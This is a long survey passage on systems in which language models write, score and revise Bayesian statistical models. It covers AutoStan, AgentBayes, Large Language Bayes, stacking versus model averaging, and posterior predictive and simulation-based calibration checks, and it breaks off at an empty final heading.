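### A language model that writes the candidates

Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, object that earlier systems for automated model search need an expert to design the set of models and the steps for searching it. In their system, GPT-4 writes each candidate as a PyMC program, so the set includes almost any model that PyMC can fit.

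The system repeats four steps. GPT-4 first proposes several programs, using the data, a short description of the data, and the best programs from the previous round. PyMC then fits the programs. The software scores them and calculates the mean and variance of their posterior predictive distributions. In response to a second prompt, GPT-4 criticises the best programs using these results. The criticism goes into the prompt for the next round, where GPT-4 revises the models.

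Li and colleagues first restricted GPT-4 to kernels like those of the Automatic Statistician. On six time series, both methods had an average error of about 0.16. GPT-4 was therefore no better than the Automatic Statistician at choosing within a fixed set, and its main advantage was that it was not limited to one.

They then removed the restriction and compared GPT-4's programs with ones written by experts. They scored the programs by leave-one-out log predictive density, which is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each observation when fitted to all the others, so higher is better. They used three versions of each of four public datasets: the original, a simulated version, and a simulated version with neutral names and no description. GPT-4's programs matched the experts' in nine of these 12 comparisons.

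Two of the three failures involved counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura, where the population fell before it recovered. Given a description saying that the data were about falcons, GPT-4 chose logistic growth, a standard ecological model in which a population rises towards a ceiling. This model cannot reproduce the initial fall, and the rounds of criticism did not correct the problem. GPT-4's program scored −173, against −142 for the expert program. On the simulated data, GPT-4 scored −179 with the description and −136 without it, because without the description it used a polynomial, which could fit a fall followed by a rise. The expert program scored −130.

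The third failure, by contrast, occurred when GPT-4 lacked the description. On simulated data about deaths after heart surgery in 12 hospitals, it used a hierarchical model when it had the description. With neutral names, it fitted an ordinary regression, and its score fell from −38 to −64. Subject knowledge can lead a modeller to the right structure or to a familiar but wrong one, and a human ecologist might also have tried logistic growth first.

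People still made some choices in this system. Li and colleagues decided in advance that the criticism would use predictive means and variances, which was enough for datasets this simple. In another test, they asked for a predator–prey model that an ecologist could interpret. This request is easy to write in a prompt but would be hard to express as a score.

### AutoStan on data with outliers

AutoStan, described in the first section, uses one coding agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, which relies on two kinds of feedback rather than a separate step for criticism. The held-out score shows whether a change improved the predictions, while the sampler diagnostics can show what went wrong with the fit. The 56 lines of instructions tell the agent to read the log of earlier attempts, give a reason for each change, and avoid random changes. File permissions prevent the agent from reading the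 test data or the scoring script.

For the main test, Dürr simulated 500 observations that followed a sine wave plus a straight line, with more noise in some places than in others. About 6% of them were outliers, shifted up or down by 10 to 15 units. The 200 test observations had no outliers. The agent had no description of the data beyond the column names, "predictor" and "response".

Dürr reports the negative of the log predictive density, so lower is better. The true process scores 1.14, but a fitted model can't be expected to reach this, partly because the calculation uses the fact that the test data contain no outliers. These were the main steps:

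| Attempt | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line with normal errors | 2.16 |
| 1 | Cubic curve with Student-t errors, which allow for outliers | 1.32 |
| 2 | Sine wave instead of the cubic curve | 1.31 |
| 5 | Noise level that varies along a curve | 1.29 |
| 8 | Separate components for outliers and ordinary data | 1.26 |
| 9 | Spread of the outliers fixed at 10 | 1.23 |
| 10 | Spread estimated again, then undone | 1.35 |
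| 11 | More flexible curve for the noise level | 1.23 |

The first change produced 90% of the total improvement. The instruction file mentions the Student-t distribution by name as something to consider, and it also asks for a deliberately simple first model, which makes the total improvement look larger. The agent deserves more credit for the later steps. It found a sine wave with nearly the right frequency, and it introduced a mixture, in which each observation y has a small probability π of being an outlier:

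y ~ (1 − π) Normal(μ(x), σ(x)) + π Normal(μ(x), σ_out)

The estimate of π was correct, at about 6%. But if the program has to estimate σ_out, the spread of the outliers, nothing in the formula determines which component represents the outliers, so different chains can give the two components opposite roles. This caused the convergence failure described in the first section, which happened on attempt 10, when the agent went back to estimating σ_out. The agent then fixed σ_out at 10 again.

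Fixing the value was reasonable for prediction, since the true shifts were 10 to 15 units. But the final model treats a number read off the data as exactly known. A statistician could instead have required σ_out to be larger than σ(x), which would separate the two roles and leave the value uncertain.

Dürr compared the result with TabPFN, a neural network trained on many synthetic tables, which predicts directly from the data without producing a readable model. AutoStan scored 1.23 and TabPFN 1.25, which means that AutoStan's model gave a typical test observation about 2% more probability. That is weak evidence that it predicts better, because AutoStan's model was the best of 15 on this test set and TabPFN was tested only once. On a smaller version of the dataset, with 68 training observations, both scored 1.12. AutoStan's clearer advantage is that a statistician can read and change its model.

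### Overfitting through repeated scoring

Every score gave the agent some information about the test observations, even though it never saw them. Suppose it tries ten variants that are exactly as good as the original model, and chance gives each score an independent error with standard deviation s. The best score will be too high by 1.54s on average. If the differences in log density between a variant and the original model have a standard deviation of 0.2 per observation, then with 75 test observations s is 0.2/√75 = 0.023, and the best variant would appear to gain about 0.036.

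One of Dürr's simulated datasets had 75 test observations and 15 groups, each with its own straight line. On its first change, the agent gave every group its own intercept and slope, which was the correct structure and scored 1.309. It went on to add curvature and then a bend in each line where the predictor is zero, and by attempt 10 the score had fallen to 1.274. The true process, which has no such bend, scored 1.263. Dürr attributes the bend to mild adaptation to the test set. This might not matter to someone who only wanted predictions, but a researcher studying the slopes could have reported a nonexistent change at zero.

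On another dataset, with 20 groups, the agent's model scored 1.401 and the true process 1.404. The agent had added Student-t errors and a separate noise level for each group, although the true errors were normal with the same noise level in every group. When the agent removed the Student-t errors as a test, the score got worse by 0.002, so it kept them. This check used the same 200 test observations, so it could easily repeat the original mistake.

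Dürr suggests cross-validation, which scores a model on several different splits of the data, or changing the test set from time to time. A simple addition would be a second test set that is not used until the search is over. Human analysts who compare a dozen models on the same held-out data have the same problem, but an agent can try far more models overnight.

### Vehtari's reply

When Dürr posted AutoStan on the Stan forum, Aki Vehtari, who co-wrote *Bayesian workflow*, was not surprised that it worked, because language models have so many published examples to learn from. Vehtari used Claude to write and edit Stan code, but did not fully automate the process. He would want to see the scores of the intermediate models, give the agent more context, and name some components for it to test.

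He also warned about overfitting and losing explainability when nobody has chosen the model's components with care. Both problems, he said, had been obvious in the Automatic Statistician years earlier. He thought that agents could speed up the exploration of models, but that their users still had to understand the output because agents "do make silly things, too".

Dürr replied that AutoStan logs every intermediate score, and that held-out scoring might control overfitting to some degree. He agreed that explainability was harder, but pointed out that people can at least read a Stan program. His own results support Vehtari's warning about overfitting more than his answer does. Reading the code helps, but it would show only what the model with the bend assumed. To suspect that the bend was false, a reader would need to know how many alternatives the agent had tried or have a reason to expect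 straight lines.

Dürr added that it was hard to find data an agent would not recognise. When he removed the names from a football dataset, Claude still inferred from the 18 units and small whole numbers that the data were sports results. Another forum user noted that all the tasks were fairly standard and wanted to see real data with a less obvious hidden structure.

Sun and colleagues presented a multi-agent system at the LAFI workshop in January 2026. Its specialised agents explore alternative models, write the programs, run them and interpret the diagnostics, and its predictions on public datasets are competitive. The system also keeps a record of its search. A reviewer could use such a record to see which models the system rejected and how often it used the score.

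### AgentBayes and the errors in the radon data

*AgentBayes*, by Farhang, Erickson and colleagues, divides the work between two language model agents. One explores the data and the fitted models by writing code and making plots. It sends a short report to the other, which writes several Stan programs at a time. The data don't have to fit into a prompt, so the system can handle much larger datasets than the system by Li and colleagues can.

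Farhang and colleagues compared AgentBayes with expert programs on five public datasets. AgentBayes had a higher leave-one-out score on four and a lower one on the falcon dataset. Three of the four gains were small. The large one was on 12,573 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in American houses, where AgentBayes scored −16,286 and the expert program −17,020. The difference is 0.058 per measurement, which means that AgentBayes's model gave a typical measurement about 6% more probability.

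Part of the gain came from two oddities that the agent noticed in the data. The variable for the house floor where radon was measured normally runs from 0 to 3, but about 2% of the records had a 9, which looked like a code for something else. The expert program treated it as the ninth floor, while the agent gave each value its own effect. The agent also noticed that the uranium level, which should be the same throughout a county, varied within 73 of 386 counties. Its model estimated the variation within counties separately from the variation between them.

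When Farhang and colleagues removed the exploring agent, the system found neither oddity and its score fell to −16,572, which was still better than the expert program's. Human experts had published and used these data without correcting either oddity, so the agent compares favourably with them.

The agent did not discover why the uranium levels varied. Farhang and colleagues later traced the variation to a data preparation error that had merged counties with the same name in different states, such as the various Franklin Counties, and affected 28% of the observations. The agent's adjustment reduced the damage to the uranium estimate but left the counties merged. Knowing the cause made it possible to separate them.

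AgentBayes selects the model with the best leave-one-out score and reports that same score, so its results are somewhat optimistic, for the same reason as AutoStan's. This bias could matter for the small gains, such as −30.5 against −30.7 on a dataset of eight schools, but it can hardly explain a difference of 734.

### Choosing the next experiment

The systems described so far work with whatever data they receive. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that also chooses which data to collect. It keeps a pool of candidate models and looks for the experiment on which their predictions differ most. Suppose one candidate predicts that a reaction's rate is 10C, where C is the concentration of a chemical, and another predicts that it is 10C/(1 + C). At a concentration of 0.03, they predict rates of 0.30 and 0.29, which a noisy measurement could not distinguish. At 3, they predict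 30 and 7.5, so one experiment would probably be enough to tell them apart.

After each experiment, the software refits the candidates and weights them, often using BIC, as the Automatic Statistician does. It asks the language model for new candidates only if the best one fits or predicts badly. In one simulated chemistry problem, it did this after 6 and 15 experiments, and a model from the second request sharply reduced the error. In some tests, the system averages the predictions of several candidates instead of choosing one, an approach the next section examines.

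Murphy tests the final predictions on new experiments whose results the search did not use, which avoids the overfitting in AutoStan. On simulated chemical reactions, the system needed fewer experiments than its competitors to reach a given accuracy. Murphy helped it by starting the pool with nine standard rate laws, apparently the same nine from which the benchmark builds its 57 problems. For one of three example reactions, the system found the correct formula after 15 experiments, and for another it found the correct formula multiplied by some unnecessary factors. For the third, it chose a law that levels off at high concentrations, although the true rate keeps rising, and its error was 0.115, compared with 0.018 for the main competitor.

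These systems used language models of very different ages, from GPT-4 in Li and colleagues' tests to GPT-5.6 Luna in Murphy's main experiments. None of the studies systematically compared language models, so it is hard to tell how much a newer one helps. When Farhang and colleagues rebuilt Li and colleagues' system and ran it on the falcon data, its score rose from −173 to −153, perhaps because of a newer language model, but the expert program still scored better, at −142.

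A model can score well and still be wrong for the question at hand. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) warns against counting a program as a success just because it runs and returns numbers, since its model may still be misspecified.

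## Averaging over many machine-written models

Most of the systems in the last section end by choosing one model and discarding others that may have scored nearly as well. Bayesian model averaging keeps all the candidates and weights each one's answer by its posterior probability. In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) applied this to machine-written programs. The user describes a problem in plain English, a language model writes many Stan programs for it, and the answer is a weighted average over the programs that run. Domke intended the method for subject experts who lack the time or training to write Bayesian models themselves.

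### How Large Language Bayes works

Let t be the description, m a program, y the data, and z the quantity that the user wants to know. The method treats the language model as a prior over programs, so p(m | t) is the probability that it writes m in response to t. Bayes' rule then gives each program a posterior probability, and the answer is an average over programs:

p(m | y, t) ∝ p(m | t) p(y | m)

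p(z | y, t) = Σₘ p(m | y, t) p(z | y, m)

Here p(y | m) is the program's marginal likelihood. Nobody can sum over every possible program, so the software works with a sample:

1. The language model writes N programs from the description, without seeing the data.
2. The software discards the programs that do not run and fits the others.
3. It estimates each program's marginal likelihood and divides it by the total to get a weight.
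4. It averages the programs' posteriors for z, using these weights.

The weights leave out p(m | t) because the sampling already accounts for it. If the language model writes one kind of program often, that kind appears often in the sample.

The weights fall off quickly. A gap of 3 in log marginal likelihood gives odds of e³, or about 20 to 1. Gaps also tend to grow with the data. A difference of 0.01 per observation becomes 10 after 1,000 observations, which gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. An average over hundreds of programs can therefore put nearly all its weight on one.

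The user no longer has to choose a likelihood, a structure or a prior, but still has to describe the problem, and some of the judgement now goes into that description. For a temperature forecasting problem, Domke wrote that neighbouring days tend to have similar weather, and asked for informative priors. For a set of opinion polls, Domke asked for a distribution over the pollsters' noise levels, which is a request for a hierarchical model. A political scientist who had never heard of hierarchical models would probably have left that request out. Both descriptions contain modelling choices by a person, as defined in the first section, so the analyses were not fully automated.

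### Rain, coins and gold

In one of Domke's tests, the user has recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days and wants a forecast for the next day. It rained on eight of the days, including the last three. Of 1,024 machine-written programs, 742 ran. One common kind treated the days as independent and gave a probability of rain of about 0.36. Another let each day's weather depend on the previous day's and gave about 0.67. The second kind tended to have higher marginal likelihoods, but one program scored higher still and received nearly all the weight in the average.

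Exact calculations for three simple models show why the second kind did better. If every day has the same unknown chance of rain, with a flat prior, the forecast is 0.38 and the marginal likelihood is 1 in 7.4 million. If the chance depends on whether it rained the day before, the forecast is 0.67 and the marginal likelihood is 1 in 460,000, which is 16 times higher, or 2.8 more on the log scale. If there is a single probability that tomorrow's weather repeats today's, the forecast is 0.78 and the marginal likelihood is slightly better still, at 1 in 260,000. The weighting therefore favours programs that account for wet and dry spells, although the user only mentioned that there might be "some kind of pattern".

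The coin problem uses the same data as the example in the first section, 14 heads in 20 tosses, with three different descriptions. For each description, the table shows a prior that the language model often wrote and the exact results for that prior.

| Description | A common prior for the chance of heads | Posterior mean | Marginal likelihood of 14 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight from the US mint, almost certainly standard | Normal(0.5, 0.01) | 0.50 | 0.037 |
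| Looks like a standard penny, not examined closely | Beta(60, 60) | 0.53 | 0.043 |
| Quite bent, probably not fair | Beta(2, 2) | 0.67 | 0.059 |

The marginal likelihoods are all similar, so the data have little influence on the weights. The answer for the mint coin is close to one half mainly because the language model wrote hundreds of programs with nearly fair coins. This is reasonable, since a prior should include knowledge of where the coin came from. But the language model also set the strength of the prior, and a user who cannot read Stan would not know how strong it was. The user was "almost completely sure" that the coin was standard, and the language model turned this into a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives a 95% probability that the chance of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52.

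In the third problem, the density of gold varies smoothly along a metal rod. The user has tested single atoms at various positions and wants to predict the results at others. This calls for a Gaussian process or something similar, and the language model had great difficulty writing one. Domke generated 16,384 programs, and only about 1% ran. With 150 measurements, the weighted average was still close to the true density, and much better than a plain average.

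Discarding programs that fail also changes the prior over models. For the opinion polls, the language model wrote many hierarchical programs, but these often failed to compile, so simple models made up a larger share of the remaining programs than of all those it wrote. Newer language models write better code, so this bias has probably shrunk since Domke's experiments.

### When none of the candidates is right

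Model averaging is clearly justified in what statisticians call the M-closed setting, where one of the candidates is the true model but the analyst doesn't know which. In an M-complete setting, the analyst could write down the true model but uses simpler candidates for convenience. In an M-open setting, the true model is not among the candidates and nobody can write it down. Large Language Bayes will nearly always be M-open, because nothing guarantees that a language model's programs include an adequate one.

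*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of how Bayesian model averaging goes wrong. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, and the eight candidate models have the same standard deviation but whole-number means from 1 to 8. As the data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging puts all its weight on the closest candidate, which has mean 3, although a mixture of the candidates with means 3 and 4 would predict better.

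The weights can also strongly favour a candidate that isn't the closest. With n observations and a sample mean of ȳ, the log odds for 3 over 4 are n(3.5 − ȳ). With 50 observations, they average 5, with a standard deviation of 7. The odds favour 3 by at least 20 to 1 in 61% of datasets, and favour 4 by at least 20 to 1 in 13%. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) describes the same behaviour, in which one model seems the only probable one, but a slightly different dataset makes another seem equally certain. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) notes that a probability close to one can mean only that a model "seems less useless than the rest".

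Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights for their predictions. The software predicts each observation yᵢ from all the others, y₋ᵢ, under each model Mₖ, and finds the weights that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ]

where the weights wₖ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In the example, with plenty of data, stacking gives the candidates at 3 and 4 weights of roughly 0.6 and 0.4. The mixture's average log predictive density is 0.01 below that of the true distribution, while the single candidate at 3 is 0.08 below. The mixture is still slightly too wide, and no choice of weights can correct this. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) notes the general limit, that a weighted sum cannot reproduce data that arose in some other way.

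In a harder test, the outcome depended on 15 variables and each candidate model used only one of them. Stacking predicted best at nearly every sample size. Surprisingly, model averaging also did badly when the candidates included the true model, because the marginal likelihood depends heavily on the width of each prior. This is especially concerning for machine-written programs, since a language model may set a prior's standard deviation to 10 or 100 arbitrarily.

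Stacking is unstable in very small samples, and *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (Le and Clarke, 2016) justifies it as the best Bayesian choice only for M-complete problems with large samples. It also ignores how often a model appears among the candidates. Yao and colleagues count this as an advantage, because adding copies of a weak model increases its influence in model averaging but not in stacking. In Large Language Bayes, however, the number of copies carries information from the description. Suppose the sample for the mint coin contained 300 nearly fair programs and one with a flat prior. Model averaging would give the flat-prior program less than 1% of the weight, whereas stacking would give it about 70% because that program predicts the 14 heads better. Stacking would therefore largely ignore that the coin came from the mint.

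### A test on three natural hazards

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), including Domke, replaced the marginal likelihood weights with stacking in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*. Their formula penalises moving away from the original weights, which could in principle preserve some of the information in the description. They predicted US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each hazard, a language model wrote 250 programs. The software removed duplicates and programs that did not run, fitted the rest to 20 counties, and scored the two averages on ten more, with higher scores being better.

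| Hazard | Largest weight in model averaging | Largest weights in stacking | Score of model averaging | Score of stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight over about two programs, while model averaging put it on one, and the predictions were equally good. The hurricane example is the most informative because stacking gave almost no weight to the program that model averaging had given nearly all of it, yet predicted just as well, so the high weight from model averaging was little reason to trust that program over the others.

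The scores also suggest that the flood programs were poor. Even if −370 is the total for all ten counties, the mean log density is −37 per county. With losses measured in millions of dollars, a forecast spread evenly between zero and a billion dollars would score −6.9 per county, or −69 in total, if all the losses fell in that range. Both averages apparently did much worse than this crude guess. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture depends on the quality and diversity of the programs.

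### Two ways to write the same model

A program's weight can also depend on how the language model happened to write it. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, demonstrates this with the eight-schools data, a standard example with one estimated effect and its standard error for each of eight schools. In the usual hierarchical model, the true effects θⱼ share a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. A program can express this in two forms:

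centred: θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ)

non-centred: ηⱼ ~ Normal(0, 1), with θⱼ = μ + τ ηⱼ

The non-centred form describes each school by η, the number of standard deviations its effect lies from the mean. If μ is 5 and τ is 10, a school with η = 1.5 has an effect of 20. Both forms define the same distribution for the effects and the data, so their marginal likelihoods are identical.

The weights differ because the software can't calculate the marginal likelihood exactly for most models. It uses a lower bound instead. If u stands for all the unknowns and q is a simple distribution that approximates their posterior, then

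log p(y) ≥ average over q of [log p(u, y) − log q(u)]

The shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to q, so the bound is lower when the approximation is worse. In the centred form, the effects have to be close together when τ is small and can be far apart when τ is large. This gives the posterior a funnel shape, which a normal distribution fits badly. In the non-centred form, the η values have a similar spread whatever τ is, so a normal distribution fits better.

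For the eight schools, the true log marginal likelihood is −31.31. With the simplest normal approximation, the bound is −31.61 for the non-centred program and −33.41 for the centred one, so the same model gets 6.1 times as much weight in its non-centred form. Averaging 2,000 draws inside the logarithm tightens the bounds, but the ratio is still 2.2. Domke's published procedure uses a better approximation that has the means and covariances of the actual posterior. Xu's version of this procedure, with 20 draws, reduced the ratio to 1.9 for the eight schools, but the ratio was 8.9 for a simulated problem with 64 groups.

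A factor of 1.9 can reverse only a close comparison, and widening one vague prior tenfold would change the weight by more. But the bound is usually tight for small models, so hierarchical models can wrongly lose to simpler ones. When Xu used the 2,000-draw bound to compare the centred program with nine simpler models of the eight schools, eight of them ranked above it even though their true marginal likelihoods were lower. Always asking for the non-centred form would not solve the problem, because in Xu's hierarchical models for yes-or-no outcomes and for counts, the centred form got more than twice the weight of the non-centred form under the simplest bound.

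Language models also differ in how often they use the centred form. Xu had six of them write a total of 360 programs for three hierarchical problems. Among the programs that Xu could classify, GPT-4o mini always used the centred form, Claude Opus 5 never did, and GPT-5.5 used it about half the time. Two analysts with the same data and description could therefore get different weights because they used different language models, and one analyst using GPT-5.5 could get different weights on two runs. Xu did not run these programs through the full procedure, so the study doesn't show how often the final answer would change noticeably.

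Xu's repair is to have the software rewrite each program using templates whose mathematics a person has checked in advance. The software confirms numerically that the rewritten program matches the original, calculates a bound for each, and keeps the higher one. This is safe in principle because both are lower bounds on the same number. The repair raised the centred program's 2,000-draw bound from −32.12 to −31.33, which put all eight simpler models back below it. Xu found that comparing simulated data was an unreliable way to detect programs that describe the same model, because the test could not distinguish normal errors from Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom. Merging those two models would remove a difference that an analyst might care about.

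The templates cover only the conversion between centred and non-centred forms, so they do not help when, for example, one program sums over a hidden variable and another samples it. Repairing some models but not others can make a comparison worse. If two bounds fall short by 10 and 9, their difference is off by only 1, but if the software can repair only the first, the error grows to 9. Domke also mentions that when a Stan program creates a half-normal prior by restricting a normal one to positive values, Stan does not rescale the density, which halves the program's weight.

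### Errors that all the programs share

Averaging helps most when the candidates make different mistakes. If half the rain programs ignore wet spells and the other half model them, the data can shift the weight towards the better half, or the average can reflect the disagreement. If every program makes the same mistake, no set of weights will remove it. Suppose the description gives an instrument's standard error as 1 and every program uses that value, but the true value is 2. Each program's 95% interval will contain a new measurement only about 67% of the time, even if the interval's centre is right. An average of programs that agree on the centre has the same coverage, and their agreement makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

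When one language model writes all the programs from one description, they are likely to share mistakes. *Calibration, Not Compilation* found that 15% to 47% of the runnable programs that language models wrote from neutral descriptions were misspecified. Those rates leave many sound programs to average over, but the errors may fall on the same problems. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested this for ordinary software, using 12 language models and 224 programming problems, and found that programs often failed on the same inputs. Majority voting gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and no combination of models beat the best single one. Mixing language models helped somewhat, but changing the prompting strategy made almost no difference. Priors elicited from language models had similarly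 strong shared errors, even when the models came from different companies.

Generating more programs, or revising them, helps only if it produces new models. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, present a method that keeps a population of programs, weights them by marginal likelihood, drops weak ones, and asks a language model to revise many of the rest. They prove that an idealised version converges to the correct posterior over models as the population grows. But their prior over models also comes from the language model. Any model that the language model would never write has a prior probability of zero, and the proof does not ensure that it will be included.

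Averaging makes it fairly easy for a person to supply the missing model, because they need to write only one program and don't have to review the others. If a statistician adds a program to 999 machine-written ones and its log marginal likelihood is 10 higher than theirs, it gets 96% of the weight. If it is only 3 higher, as may happen with a small dataset, it gets 2%. In that case, the statistician would have to decide how much extra prior weight the program deserves.

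## Checking a model automatically: what it catches and what it misses

Somebody has to notice that a model is missing before a statistician can add it to an average. The posterior weights don't help, because they add up to 1 however badly all the candidates fit. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2011) argue that Bayesian updating cannot reveal that every model under consideration is wrong, so checking a model against the data has to be done separately. Software can now do much of this checking. In the largest test so far, automatic checks caught most of the statistical errors that researchers had planted in Bayesian programs, while ordinary software tests caught none. But a check can only find faults that show up in the features of the data it examines.

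### Why updating cannot show that every model is wrong

Suppose a helpline counts its calls on each of 50 days, and the daily counts have a mean of 3 and a variance of 9. An analyst fits a Poisson model, the standard model for counts, which assumes that the variance equals the mean. The posterior for the rate then depends on the data only through the number of days and the total number of calls, 150. With a flat prior, the posterior has a mean of 3.02 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Both would be the same if the counts had a variance of 3, as the model assumes, so the analyst can't detect the excess variance from the posterior. The 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 3.5, but if the true variance is 9, intervals calculated this way contain the true mean only about 74% of the time.

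Gelman and Shalizi's argument has two premises. The first is mathematical and says that Bayes' rule can only move probability among the possibilities that the prior allows. The second comes from their experience. They have never seen a social science model that came close to containing the whole truth, and however many specifications they think of, there are always others they had not thought of. If both premises hold, the posterior tends to concentrate on the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real process, but it does not show how small that divergence is.

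The best available model may be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. The Poisson model estimates the helpline's average well, but it implies that ten or more calls arrive on only about one day in 900. A negative binomial model with the same mean and a variance of 9 implies one day in 25, because it lets the variance exceed the mean. A manager who used the Poisson model to plan staffing would be badly prepared for busy days.

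Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis doesn't repair this, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and nobody can calculate the probability of these 50 counts under "some other model". Gelman and Shalizi add that even if somebody could, the extra hypothesis would generally change the posterior a great deal rather than slightly correct it.

Some Bayesians reply that the analyst should widen the set of models. Mark Schervish argued in a 1995 textbook, which Gelman and Shalizi quote, that anyone willing to entertain further models should include them and compute the posterior over the larger set. This works well for the helpline, because the negative binomial includes the Poisson as a limiting case and the posterior for its extra parameter would quickly show that the variance is too large for a Poisson. Gelman and Shalizi often expand models in this way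 themselves. But the analyst has to suspect the variance first, and the larger model still assumes, for instance, that the days are independent, an assumption that would fail if busy days came in runs. Even nonparametric models, which let the data determine the shape of a distribution, make such assumptions. A prior covering everything compatible with what the analyst knows would be "a mess we simply could not work with".

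Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, would keep Bayesian comparison but report only the odds between models. Someone who reports odds of a million to one for model A over model B need not believe that A is true, and can add a third model to the comparison at any time. They still want model checks, partly to judge whether a conclusion about the model also holds in the world and partly to suggest new models. They accept that inventing models lies outside Bayesian theory.

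These replies do not answer the practical point that someone or something still has to find out what the current set lacks. Gelman and Shalizi give an example from research on American state legislatures. The usual regression assumed that redrawing the electoral districts shifts partisan bias by the same amount everywhere. A graph of the data and the fitted lines showed that the slopes differed between states with and without new districts. In the revised model, redrawing mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favoured. The researchers had no rival model in mind when they drew the graph.

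### Posterior predictive checks

The usual way to look for such faults is to compare the real data with data that the fitted model generates. Gelman, Meng and Stern wrote in 1996 that any meaningful Bayesian analysis should at least include a check of whether the model gives a reasonable summary of the data. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) traces the posterior predictive check to papers from 1967 and 1984. It has four steps:

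1. Draw a value of the parameters from the posterior.
2. Simulate a replicated dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate a test quantity T, such as the variance, for the replicated data.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and find how often the replicated T is at least as large as the real one.

The result is the posterior predictive p-value,

p = Pr( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y )

where y is the real data and y_rep a replicated dataset. A value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like the real data in this respect.

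For the helpline, let T be the variance. If the rate is exactly 3, the variances of replicated sets of 50 counts centre on 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.65. Uncertainty about the rate raises this to about 0.70. The real counts have a variance of 9, which is more than eight standard deviations above the centre, so the p-value is practically zero. The failure also suggests trying a model with a larger variance.

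If the test statistic T is the mean, the replicated means centre on 3, which is also the mean of the real data, so the p-value is about 0.5. The Poisson model passes easily because fitting it matched its mean to the data, and passing a check is informative only if the model could have failed it.

A failure may also be unimportant. Suppose the helpline had 50,000 counts with a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.1. The replicated variances would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the model would clearly fail, yet its 95% interval would still contain the true rate 94.6% of the time. Gelman and Shalizi expect every model to fail given enough data, and they check models to learn how each one fails. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asked them how an analyst should decide when a discrepancy matters. In their *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013),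 they admitted that they were still struggling with this in their applied work.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, shows how much depends on the choice of T. He simulated 50 points from a gentle curve with some extreme outliers and fitted a straight line with normal errors. The curve was visible in a plot. To measure it, he added up the errors of the two end points and subtracted those of the two middle points. The p-value was 0.116, so the check did not reject the straight line. When he fitted a curve with errors that allowed for outliers, the coefficient for curvature was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26. This second model was the one that had generated the data, but when he looked for faults in it, he thought he saw a slight twist in the outliers. A test quantity for the twist gave a p-value of 0.032, low enough to reject the true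 model by the usual standard.

Kruschke concludes that analysts should skip the p-value, add the suspected feature to the model, and estimate it. This is good advice when the larger model is easy to write. But his curvature measure used only four of the 50 points, and a better one would probably have found the curve. His own method also began with a person noticing a pattern in a plot. He suggests that this perception may be a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the mind weighs a large stock of familiar patterns. An automatic system also needs a stock of patterns, whether it then calculates a p-value or fits a larger model.

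### Testing the computation on simulated data

A model can fail a predictive check because the model is wrong or because the software computed the posterior incorrectly. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a way to test the computation separately. For the helpline, the software would draw a rate from the prior, simulate 50 counts with that rate, and fit the model to them to get, say, 99 independent posterior draws. The rank is the number of those draws that are below the rate that generated the counts, and it can be anything from 0 to 99.

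The software repeats this several hundred times. If the program is correct, all ranks are equally likely, because, given the counts, the rate that produced them has the same distribution as the posterior draws. If the program's posteriors were half as wide as they should be, the generating rate would too often lie near or beyond the edge of the draws. The five lowest and five highest ranks would turn up in about 41% of simulations instead of 10%. The method needs a prior that software can draw from, so it can't be used with the improper priors discussed earlier.

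Simulation-based calibration checking does not use the real data. A correctly written Poisson program therefore passes whether the helpline's own counts have a variance of 3 or 9, because the simulated counts are Poisson either way. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) state in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that the method cannot reveal a mismatch between the model and the process behind the real data, and they recommend combining it with predictive checks.

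They also show that this method depends on the choice of test quantity. Analysts had nearly always ranked the parameters themselves. A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes that check, because the generating rate is also a draw from that prior. Modrák and colleagues recommend also ranking the likelihood, the probability of the simulated counts under each rate. The generating rate usually fits the counts much better than random draws from the prior, so its likelihood would nearly always rank high and the faulty program would fail.

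### Errors that ordinary software tests miss

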